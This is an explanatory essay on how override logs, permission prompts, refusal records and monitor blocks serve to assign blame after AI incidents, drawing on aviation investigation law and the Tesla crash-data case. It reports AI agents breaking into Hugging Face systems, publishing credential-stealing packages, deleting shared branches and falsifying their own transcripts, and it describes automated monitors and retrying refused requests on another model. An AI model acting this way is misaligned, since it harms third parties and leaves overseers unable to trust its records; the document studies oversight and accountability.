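# Using override logs and refusal records to assign blame after AI incidents

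## What is recorded when people and monitors step in, and what blame means

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions as well as answer questions. It can run commands, edit files, send messages and change records in other systems. Companies that build or use agents put checks on them. Some checks are software that stops an action automatically, while others pause to ask a person. Chatbots have checks too, mainly the refusals their developers train into them. Most of these checks can leave a record. When something goes wrong, the companies involved use that record to work out who was at fault, and courts, regulators and insurers may later do the same.

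An override log is the record of overrides, approvals and dismissed warnings, with the time of each and any reasons people gave. A refusal record shows that a model declined a request, or answered it with a warning or a referral to help. The developer is the company that builds an AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. The reviewer is the person whose job is to approve, check or stop what the system does.

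### The kinds of record

The simplest entry is a monitor block, which records that an automated check stopped an action before it took effect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such check in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A second model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, and decides whether a risky command may run. If it denies the command, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer route. After three denials in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and asks a human, or ends the process if there is no screen on which to ask. The developer's software creates the entry, though the deployer may have written some of the rules. By itself, a block shows that a check judged an action to be against a rule. It doesn't show that the action would have done harm, or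 that the danger ended there, since the agent can keep working and try something else.

A permission prompt puts the decision to a person instead. In its monitoring guide for Claude Code, Anthropic lists what the software logs at that point: whether the answer was accept or reject, and where the answer came from. An acceptance can come from a person who clicked "yes" once, from a person who clicked "yes, and don't ask again", from a script that the deployer installed, or from a standing rule that nobody looked at that day. In an ordinary interactive session, the "don't ask again" click appears once as a human decision, and every later action that it covers appears as automatic. A long column of accepted actions may therefore rest on a single click from weeks before. Sometimes no person clicked at all. OpenAI (2026), in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, describes how the company hands some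 approvals for its own coding agent, Codex, to a second AI agent, so that people face fewer interruptions. (Where people do see the prompts, in Claude Code, they accept 93% of them.)

The deployer usually holds these entries, if anyone kept them. Anthropic's Cowork agent exports events only after an administrator supplies an address to send them to. Claude Code's exported log omits the text of prompts and the details of commands by default, so an investigator may learn from the log that somebody approved a command at 14:07 but not what the command was.

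An override is a person's decision to go ahead despite a warning or block, or to reverse a system's decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, gives the example of a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on a patient. The reviewer's act creates the entry, and the deployer's system stores it. The entry shows when the reviewer disagreed with the system and perhaps the reason the reviewer gave. It can't show which of them was right, and it may not even identify the reviewer. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) follows a company that spent about 32 person-hours setting up a logging system, partly to meet the European Union's record-keeping rule. The log identified the client organisation but not the individual overseer. Recording the overseer's identity would have required changes to the login and logging systems and possibly conflicted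 with data privacy.

People also close warnings without answering them, and the effect depends on the product. In Claude Code, closing the permission prompt counts as a rejection and the action does not run. On a hospital prescribing screen, closing an alert may let the order go through. The deployer's software normally records the dismissal, and the deployer keeps the record. An entry can wrongly indicate that a person dismissed a warning. Until a software update changed the labels, Anthropic had Claude Code log certain failures of the prompt itself, such as an input stream that closed while the question was pending, under the label for a user who had clicked "No". Other warnings never reach a person. The auto mode scanner, which checks web pages and files for hostile instructions, puts its warning into the text that the agent reads, so a log entry for that warning is not evidence that a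 person saw it.

Some model refusals are much easier to find afterwards than others. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for companies that build on its models, describes three kinds. A separate classifier can cut off the answer, and the response then carries a refusal label and can include a category, such as "cyber", and a short explanation. The system can reject the input with an error code. The model can also decline in ordinary prose, without a refusal label, so somebody has to read the reply to identify it as a refusal. The developer's system creates all three, and the deployer receives a copy that it may or may not keep. A deployer who counts only errors will miss the labelled refusals, because they arrive as successful responses. A logged refusal also doesn't prove that the user saw one. Anthropic's servers can pass a refused request to another model, and the Claude Code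 log then contains the first refusal with a marker that the user did not see it.

An investigator has to piece together a refusal, a similar request in other words, and an answer from separate log entries. The second request may have come from a determined user, from a user whose harmless question the classifier misjudged, or from the deployer's own software following Anthropic's recommendations. In the same guide, Anthropic instructs companies to remove or rephrase the refused message, or clear the conversation, before going on, and recommends an automatic retry on a different model. The pattern can matter in lawsuits that depend on chatbot logs, partly because it looks like somebody getting round a safeguard. The user, the deployer and the developer may each hold a different part of the exchange, and the deployer's part may lack the refused message.

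An internal flag is a mark that a company's own system or staff put on an account, conversation or action as possibly dangerous. The company holds the flag, and the user may never learn of it. For Anthropic's consumer products, *How long do you store my data?* says that a conversation a user deletes normally leaves the back-end systems within 30 days. If the automated safety systems flagged it as breaking the usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven, so the scores can remain after the text is gone. Staff also record incidents in an internal Anthropic log of misbehaving agents, including one that deleted branches of a shared code repository after misinterpreting an instruction. A flag is evidence of suspicion at a certain time, but separate evidence is needed to show whether a person then looked at it.

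The EU's AI Act will require some logging for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the three purposes these logs must serve: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and monitoring its operation. Assigning blame is not one of them. According to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), the provider (roughly, the developer) and the deployer must each keep logs for at least six months, but only the logs under their control. An authority can get access to the provider's logs by making a reasoned request. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logging duty starts on 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

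### Four meanings of blame

Asking who is to blame for an incident can mean asking who contributed to it, who was morally at fault, who is legally liable or who should be disciplined at work, and the answers often differ.

Causal contribution is the least demanding of these. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Investigation report terminology* defines a contributing factor as something without which the accident would probably not have happened, or would probably have been less serious, or without which another contributing factor would probably not have arisen. A reviewer who approves a harmful action will nearly always meet that test. The designer of the warning and the manager who decided how many warnings one person should handle may well meet it too. Meeting the test does not by itself show that someone did anything wrong.

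Moral fault depends on whether a person could and should have acted differently, given what they knew. Gaube and colleagues say the capacity to intervene depends on understanding enough to recognise that something is wrong and having enough control to act. They warn of badly designed oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to prevent it. A reviewer in that position can be the nearest human cause of an accident yet bear very little moral fault. No official body rules on moral fault as such, but managers, jurors and journalists have views on it, and those views influence decisions that are formally about something else.

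Legal liability means the law makes a party pay or punishes it. According to an Australian judgment quoted in the legal journal Hearsay, the purpose of proof at law, "unlike science or philosophy, is to apportion legal responsibility." The same passage adds that once a party proves causation to the general standard, the common law treats it as certain. A court therefore treats causation the same way whether it finds it 51% or 99% likely. A party that did nothing wrong can also be liable, as when an employer is held liable for an employee's carelessness at work.

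Workplace discipline depends on whether an employee broke a rule or fell below the employer's standard, and it doesn't require an accident. An employer can dismiss a reviewer for skipping a compulsory check even if the action turned out to be harmless and gave nobody grounds to sue. It can also decide not to discipline a reviewer whose mistake cost the company a great deal in court.

### Who decides, and how sure they must be

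*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) treats accountability as a procedure in which an actor answers to a forum that can question it, judge it and require a correction. A log may be evidence in that procedure but cannot replace it. After an AI incident, several forums may look at the same log, and they need different degrees of certainty.

| Forum | What it decides | Standard of proof |
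|---|---|---|
| Internal review | What went wrong inside the company, and whether anyone faces discipline | No uniform standard; company policy, contracts and employment law set it |
| Safety investigation | Which factors contributed, and how to prevent a repeat | "Probable", which the ATSB puts at more than 66% |
| Civil court | Who is liable for the loss, and for how much of it | Usually more than 50% (the "balance of probabilities" or "preponderance of the evidence") |
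| Criminal court | Whether a defendant is guilty of an offence | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Regulator | Whether a company broke the rules, and what penalty follows | Varies with the statute; often the civil standard |
| Insurer | Whether the policy covers the loss | The policy's terms; a dispute can go to a civil court |

American law also has a middle standard, "clear and convincing evidence". In a question at a 1996 US Supreme Court oral argument, a justice placed it between the ordinary civil standard and the criminal one.

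The safety investigator is the only one in the table that does not assign blame. According to the ATSB's *Purpose of safety investigations*, the bureau's functions do not include apportioning blame or providing a means of determining liability. Yet the bureau told the Parliament of Australia that it requires more certainty than a civil court does, at least about factors close to the accident. After a Fairchild Metro 23 aircraft crashed in Queensland on 7 May 2005, lawyers for the aviation regulator argued at the inquest that the bureau's methods were unintentionally biased towards organisational causes. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reports that the coroner found no bias, but questioned why "probably" should mean 66% for human behaviour, and thought that issues of high and low relevance should not need the same level of proof.

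The forums also test different causal links. ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* explains that the bureau judges each factor against the next one in the chain, whereas inquiries into responsibility generally judge each factor against the accident itself. Suppose investigators are 70% sure that a confusing screen made a reviewer miss a warning, and 70% sure that the missed warning led to the accident. Each link clears the bureau's 66% threshold. But if the two judgments are independent, the chance that both hold is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, just short of what a civil court needs. The safety report could therefore properly list the screen as a contributing factor, and a court could properly decline to find on the same evidence that the screen caused the loss. Conversely, a direct cause that is 60% likely would meet the court's standard but not the bureau's.

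### What a log entry leaves out

A log can show when a warning appeared and when somebody pressed a button. It doesn't show whether the warning was believable, whether the person read it, or whether they could have acted on it, and most of what people mean by fault depends on these facts.

How believable a warning is depends largely on its precision, which is the share of warnings of that kind that turn out to be right. Investigators can't determine precision from a single warning because it depends on the outcomes of hundreds of others. Whether the reviewer read the warning is even harder to establish. Claude Code can trace how long a request waited for a permission decision, but Anthropic leaves tracing off by default, and a two-minute wait could mean that the reviewer was studying the command or was away from the desk.

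Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, gives the most exact account of one finding of fact, whether a human was able to intervene. That depends on whether a person had the authority to stop the action and enough time to use it at the point of decision. A bare log of actions, times and permissions records neither, so two incidents with opposite answers can leave identical logs. Janssen shows this with a constructed example, and the experiment that would test it on panels of expert readers has no results yet. I think the example is enough to show that identical logs are possible, but how many real logs are this bare is an open question.

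Shi and DiFranzo offer some indirect evidence on this. Of 63 public papers and documents about agent systems, they found that 37 clearly described traces or monitoring, but only 6 clearly described a checkpoint before the consequential action. They chose documents rich in technical detail, and one person did the primary coding. Companies may also have controls they never describe in public, so the counts reflect only what an outsider can reconstruct from published material.

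Better logs would help. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, proposes that systems also record transfers of authority, oversight checkpoints and who owned the final decision. But the party filling in those fields will often have a stake in the answers. Cryptographic signatures do not solve this problem. Kainan and Hershman explain in *Agentic process evidence* (2026) that a valid signature shows that a known signer produced the record and that nobody has altered it since. The record may still be incomplete or false. For example, if a deployer's signed log has "yes" in the field "reviewer had authority to stop the action", the signature proves that the deployer's system wrote "yes", but not that the reviewer had that authority.

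### The worked case

The following incident is invented, and later calculations use its figures.

One reviewer gets 100 flagged agent actions per working day, and each takes 5 minutes to check properly. Past records show that 1 flag in 100 is a real danger. The reviewer approves the 61st flagged action of the day, which deletes customer records and causes a $50,000 loss.

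## Keeping the safety investigation apart from the blame inquiry

In the worked case, the deployer has lost $50,000 and knows who approved the deletion. Before anyone interviews the reviewer, the company has to decide what the interview is for. If it wants to prevent the next loss, the most useful answer would be something like "by then I was approving anything that looked like routine cleanup", because the company could respond by cutting the number of flags or sharing them out. If it wants to decide who pays or who loses a job, the same answer admits fault, and a sensible reviewer will say instead that the command looked normal. The log is the same in both cases, but it doesn't contain the reviewer's reasons, and people stop volunteering their reasons once they expect blame.

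A company or a state can hold both a safety investigation and a blame inquiry, but it is difficult to keep what people say in one from becoming evidence in the other. Civil aviation has worked on this problem since the mid-twentieth century, and several proposals for AI borrow from its rules.

### Aviation's rules

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Courts and regulators may still apportion blame, but only in separate proceedings. The annex also lists material that the investigating state should normally keep for the investigation alone, including witness statements, cockpit voice recordings, and the investigators' analysis and opinions. The state can release any of it if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs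 the likely damage to the current and future investigations.

The United States adds a rule of evidence. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and publishes a report with a finding of probable cause. A federal statute, 49 USC 1154(b), bars every part of that report from civil suits for damages. The NTSB's regulations apply the bar to the Board's own report but not to its investigators' factual reports, which record details such as instrument readings and the position of the wreckage. The investigators can testify to facts but must not give opinions. A family suing an airline can therefore use the investigators' measurements but has to hire its own expert to explain what they mean. The bar does not protect anyone in a criminal trial.

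The NTSB may not release cockpit voice recordings to the public, though it publishes the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. Someone suing over a crash can get more only if a judge reviews the material privately and decides a fair trial requires it, and the judge must then restrict who hears it. Pilots are recorded throughout their working day, and they would have good reason to object if anyone could play the recordings.

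These rules apply after an accident. For mistakes that don't lead to one, American aviation has had a confidential reporting system since 1976, run by NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can send a report to NASA, which removes the names before sharing it. If the aviation regulator, the FAA, learns of the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence, provided that the pilot reported within 10 days, the mistake was inadvertent, and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the past five years. The immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents or cases that show the pilot to be unqualified. In the worked case, a scheme like this would protect a reviewer who reported approving the 40th action without reading it, if no harm followed, but it wouldn't protect the same reviewer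 over the 61st.

In the European Union, Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and others in aviation to report listed kinds of occurrence within 72 hours, and it protects those who report. Authorities may not use the reports to attribute blame, employers may not penalise staff for what they reported, and member states may not bring proceedings over inadvertent breaches they know about only from a report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies.

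### Where the separation gave way

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were on course to collide over Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich instructed the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's onboard collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb, while the Boeing's issued one to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

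A log of those seconds would show only a crew overriding a correct warning. The German investigators also found that the rules on whether to obey the controller or the system were incomplete and partly contradictory. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while a colleague rested, and maintenance work on the night of the crash had disabled the controller's visual collision alert. On 1 October 2002, three months after the crash, the investigators recommended that pilots follow the onboard system even against a controller's instruction, and the international rules changed the next year.

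That is roughly what a safety investigation should achieve, but it didn't protect the people involved from blame. In February 2004 a man whose wife and two children had died in the crash killed the controller. In September 2007 a Swiss court acquitted four Skyguide employees and convicted four others of negligent homicide, giving three of them suspended prison sentences and one a fine. Annex 13 allowed the trial because it was a separate proceeding, but that separation gave no one immunity. Anyone at Skyguide who had talked frankly to the investigators about night staffing had described practices that prosecutors later treated as criminal negligence.

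The courts took much longer over Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. According to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026), French investigators found that ice had probably blocked the airspeed sensors, that the autopilot disengaged, and that the crew, whose training had not thoroughly prepared them for the fault, reacted wrongly and failed to correct a stall. The voice recording was supposed to be protected, but in October 2011 a book printed cockpit conversation that the investigators had not released, over their protests.

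A Paris court acquitted Air France and the manufacturer, Airbus, in April 2023. It found that both companies had been negligent but found no certain causal link to the crash. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed that judgment and convicted both of corporate manslaughter, holding them "solely and entirely responsible". It fined each company €225,000, the maximum. DW reports that both said they would appeal, so the convictions may not be final.

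According to the aviation magazine Airways, the appeal court called the crash a "foretold catastrophe" that the companies could have prevented by dealing sooner with known risks, including sensor icing and inadequate pilot training. A company usually learns of a risk because people report earlier trouble, so the same reports that allow an airline to learn about icing also allow a court to find that the airline knew about it. The legal term for such knowledge is notice, and a deployer's log of dismissed warnings can be evidence of it in the same way.

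### An investigation by invitation

AI has no equivalent of the NTSB. The closest thing to an outside accident investigation so far took place at OpenAI. During an internal test in July 2026, the company's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

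METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms under which three investigators worked at OpenAI. They spent six days on its premises, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back after they raised questions about gaps in the data. OpenAI fixed the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The parties agreed on seven questions, including one added at OpenAI's request about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators could ask for data but had no direct access to it on OpenAI's infrastructure. They couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, and it limited the report to thirty verbatim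 excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

The investigators received about 1,300 agent transcripts, which OpenAI attested were unredacted, and spoke at some length with nine researchers. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes.

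Some readers still refused to call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could decline to invite anyone next time. They also objected to the narrow date range and to the use of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse transcripts too long for three people to read. METR lists its use of the model as a limitation and can't rule out that the model misled it. The Decoder reports that METR had wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, but it got neither here. Platformer points out that OpenAI had no obligation to make this level of detail public. The return visits are evidence of good faith, though METR had no way to insist on them.

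METR says it was "consciously aware" that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have had much less reason to worry about discouraging invitations.

I think the choice of questions departs further from aviation practice than the redactions do. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise extended, and how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were. An aviation investigator would normally want to examine an operator's equivalents of all three. Aviation keeps blame out by restricting how others may use the findings, but leaves investigators free to examine the company as closely as anyone else. The terms at OpenAI kept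 much of the company's conduct out of the findings. OpenAI's own account did not fill every gap either. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that it omitted the specific prompt researchers had given the agents.

Meanwhile the blame inquiry had begun. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena. OpenAI conceded in its report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". No equivalent of 49 USC 1154(b) would keep that sentence out of a lawsuit. American courts don't let claimants use repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, but many don't apply that rule to a company's report on what went wrong.

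Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, want Congress to create a federal investigator modelled on the NTSB. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real': Experts Call for New Federal Investigative Agency* quotes their proposal for a body that could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. Clear triggers would open an investigation, which would be limited to the incident. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a proposal from the Aspen Policy Academy, a policy training programme, for a standard procedure for states, designed for Utah. Subpoena power would end the dependence on invitations, but it wouldn't by itself make witnesses frank. If a legislature copied only the NTSB's powers, every employee would have reason to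 fear the investigator.

### What companies must report

An investigator can't start until somebody discloses the incident, and the AI reporting laws mix the two purposes that aviation separates. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists several aims for the reporting duty for high-risk systems, including an early warning system for authorities and "clear accountability for providers".

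| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Applicable since 2 August 2026, with doubtful practical reach |
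| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same harms; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Article 55 in force; the code is voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |

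Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, the reporting deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, but the provider must report sooner if it establishes a likely causal link between the AI system and the incident. The provider then carries out its own investigation. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

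It is unclear whether Article 73 binds many companies yet. The EU postponed most duties for high-risk systems along with the logging duty, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so its start date has not changed. But the provisions that define a high-risk system are in Chapter III, so a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on until those provisions apply.

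The delay doesn't affect the duties for general-purpose models, the National Law Review reports. Their weakness is the definition of a serious incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that legislators wrote the definition for AI systems with a particular use, and that "property" in it seems to mean physical objects. On that reading, a purely digital break-in would not count. The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither is binding. It is also unclear whether the duties cover models that a company never put on the EU market, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI did report that attack to the EU's AI Office. It didn't report that in May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to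 steal credentials.

California's law has a higher threshold. Three of its four categories require physical harm or, for catastrophic risk, harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, conclude that the Hugging Face attack arguably fell outside all four, and outside the New York and Illinois laws that use the same definition. They also point out that a regulator often can't tell whether an incident shows increased risk until it has the information a report is supposed to supply. When a report is required, it need only give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and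 a short description. California's governor has ordered officials to recommend a wider definition. According to PYMNTS, a bill in Congress would require notice to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering certain dangerous incidents.

The duties in the table are less likely to cover less dramatic incidents. Probably none of the three would cover the worked case, since deleted customer records are neither a bodily injury nor, on the narrow reading, damaged property. If the customers were in the EU, data protection law might require the company to notify a regulator within 72 hours. But that regulator would ask about the customers' data and might never learn how many flags the reviewer had to handle.

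### Whether protection shields the company

Victims have reason to distrust protected inquiries. Investigators interview the best witnesses first, while memories are fresh, and the law then bars victims from using much of what those witnesses said. If the company has also chosen the investigator and the questions, protection could let it look cooperative while giving victims very little.

Defenders of the aviation model reply that it protects statements and analysis but leaves the raw records available to courts. An American claimant can obtain flight data, maintenance records and the investigators' factual reports, and question the same witnesses under oath. In an AI case, the equivalent would give the court the permission log, the agent's commands and the refusal labels, but withhold the reviewer's safety interview and the investigators' conclusions.

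I find the reply persuasive about agent transcripts. Cockpit voice recordings are protected to spare the pilots and keep them candid. That reason doesn't apply to transcripts, even if the two look similar, because an agent doesn't need a promise of confidentiality before it writes down its reasoning. A reviewer's typed reason for an override is harder to classify, because it is both part of the raw log and a statement by a person who may later face blame.

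The reply is weaker when the raw records are expensive to analyze. METR used about $400,000 worth of model access to make sense of its transcripts and still couldn't check much of the analysis by hand. A customer suing over a $50,000 loss could receive every raw file and be unable to afford to analyze them. Withholding the investigator's analysis therefore hurts an AI claimant more than the family of an air passenger, whose expert has an established method for reading a flight recorder. The NTSB's distinction between factual reports and conclusions would help. An investigator could publish a reconstruction of who did what and when, which anyone could use in court, and withhold only the interviews and the judgment about causes.

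Abolishing protection wouldn't necessarily give victims the analysis, because companies can try to shield it by having lawyers commission it and then claiming legal privilege. After its 2019 data breach, the American bank Capital One argued that privilege covered a report by the security firm Mandiant. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report, because the bank would have commissioned much the same one even without the prospect of a lawsuit. The claimants still had to litigate to get it, and other companies could respond to the case by putting less in writing.

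The EU offers companies some protection. Under its code of practice, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Institute for Law & AI suggests going further, with a safe harbour like aviation's that would protect a company from sanctions for what it reports. The amended AI Act also limits the use of information the AI Office collects under its new supervisory powers to the purposes of the Act. Those purposes include fines, so a company's frank answers to the Office may still be used against it.

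Claimants can use open raw records only if the records still exist. The same amendments let the AI Office order companies it supervises to retain data, and the Institute for Law & AI wants California to make developers keep evidence of an incident for five years. Where no such order or duty applies, the company that the log might incriminate often decides how long to keep it.

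## Securing the records and testing whether they can be believed

Most logs are deleted on a schedule. In the worked case, the deployer might keep the reviewer's approvals for 30 days, the developer might keep its copy of the agent's commands for a different period, and the hosting company might overwrite its server log within a week. Someone has to stop these deletions before anyone argues about what the entries mean.

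The job then has five steps:

1. Preserve the records before examining them. Make an exact copy and work only on the copy. Save the settings that applied that day too, including the monitor's rules, the permissions and the version of the model.
2. Establish who has held each record since the incident, and who was able to change it.
3. Check for gaps and clock errors.
4. Compare the log with a source that its holder does not control.
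5. Write down what the system never recorded, so that nobody later takes an empty field as proof that nothing happened.

Counting is the easiest way to find a gap. The reviewer in the worked case gets 100 flagged actions a day, so if the log holds 97 decisions, either three records are missing or the reviewer never answered three of the flags. Other gaps appear only as odd patterns. In its investigation at OpenAI, METR noticed that many agents' runs broke off early on 12 July, in two batches that had started at different times, and could not find out why.

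Clock errors can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose the server recorded the deletion at 14:07:05 and the reviewer's computer recorded the approval at 14:07:12. The agent seems to have acted seven seconds before anybody approved, which would clear the reviewer. But both machines also recorded the reviewer's login that morning, the server at 09:00:00 and the reviewer's computer at 09:00:10. If the reviewer's clock stayed ten seconds ahead of the server's all day, the approval came at 14:07:02 by the server's clock, three seconds before the deletion.

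### When the holder says there is no record

The party that a log could incriminate is usually the one holding it, and the reviewer who may lose a job over the entries usually has no copy. An investigator who is told that a record doesn't exist therefore has to keep looking, as the lawyers in *Benavides v. Tesla* did.

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Within minutes the car's computer packed its video and sensor data into a single file, a "collision snapshot", and sent it to Tesla. Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car marked its copy for deletion.

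*Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes the plaintiffs' requests for that data, which began in May 2023. Tesla searched its servers under two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip. It found no snapshot under either, concluded that the car had never sent one, and told the plaintiffs so. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and proof that the car had transmitted it to Tesla, which had possessed the data all along.

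In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui describe how a hacker known as greentheonly found the crash data within minutes in a forensic copy of the Autopilot computer's contents. He had strongly opposed Tesla's proposal to switch the computer on to see what it held. Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' forensic engineer, testified that switching it on starts automatic processes, which can include software updates, and that these put the crash data at risk. The computer had already been switched on in June 2019, when a police investigator took it to a Tesla service centre. A technician there later swore he had never powered it on, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the unit had transmitted data that day.

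Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), which draws on the trial transcripts, explains how the plaintiffs obtained the server logs. The recovered data included the snapshot's file name, digital fingerprint and exact server path, so the plaintiffs could demand particular logs instead of asking Tesla to search again. The logs confirmed that Tesla had stored the file since the evening of the crash. Electrek calls the affair a cover-up. Its chronology of the logs is shaky, because it has Tesla producing them in May 2025 under threat of a sanctions hearing, when the judge had already ruled on sanctions in April.

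The judge, Beth Bloom, held that Tesla had been negligent, but she was not persuaded that it had wilfully withheld the data or tried to destroy it. The plaintiffs had asked her to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat the car as defective. Penalties that severe usually require wilfulness or bad faith, harm to the other side's case, and a finding that a milder penalty would not be enough. The plaintiffs had the data three months before trial, so she ordered Tesla to pay the fees and costs of recovering and testing it. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. That testimony doesn't establish who deleted the copy or why.

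Both sides used the data once it was available. Tesla's lawyer called it "amazingly helpful" because, in his view, it proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs stressed that the car had not warned McGee that the road was ending. Electrek reports that the data contained no alert telling him to take over. The lack of a recorded alert is good evidence that none was issued only if the system would have recorded one, and Moore had found logs showing that Tesla's systems could issue such alerts.

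The dispute probably cost Tesla more than the judge's order did. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that it was likely to have had a "significant impact" on the jury, which held Tesla 33% liable in a $243 million verdict. (Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, Insurance Journal (2026) reports, and Tesla's appeal was pending in July, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting it.)

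### Hash chains

The fingerprint that helped the plaintiffs can also protect a log from later editing. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, its fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody can practically construct a second text to match a given fingerprint. In a hash chain, each log entry contains the previous entry's fingerprint, and the software includes that fingerprint when it calculates the next one.

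Here are three entries from the worked case, with invented four-character fingerprints. Real ones are commonly 64 characters long.

| Entry | What it records | Fingerprint of the entry before | Its own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:05:40, screen shows the proposed deletion | none | 4c1a |
| 2 | 14:07:02, reviewer approves | 4c1a | 9e72 |
| 3 | 14:07:05, command runs | 9e72 | b305 |

Suppose a manager later edits entry 1 to add that the screen also showed a red warning. The fingerprint of entry 1 changes to d8f0. Entry 2 still carries the original fingerprint, 4c1a, so anyone who checks the chain will see that somebody altered entry 1.

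The manager can hide the edit by recalculating the fingerprints of entries 2 and 3 as well, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The chain then looks valid but ends in a new fingerprint instead of b305. To catch this, somebody outside the company must already hold b305. The deployer could send the latest fingerprint to its insurer every evening, though this wouldn't catch a manager who altered that day's entries at 3 p.m., before the fingerprint was sent. An outside copy also exposes a missing final entry, which the chain alone can't do, because entries 1 and 2 make a valid chain without entry 3.

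A fingerprint cannot reveal an event that the software never logged. If the screen did show a red warning and the software didn't record it, all three entries will still pass every check, including hash chain and signature checks. They will also pass if the clock was wrong, or if a script clicked "approve" under the reviewer's name.

### Logs that the AI system can write to

An AI agent with access to its own log may also be able to change it. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the Hugging Face incident, always on a small scale.

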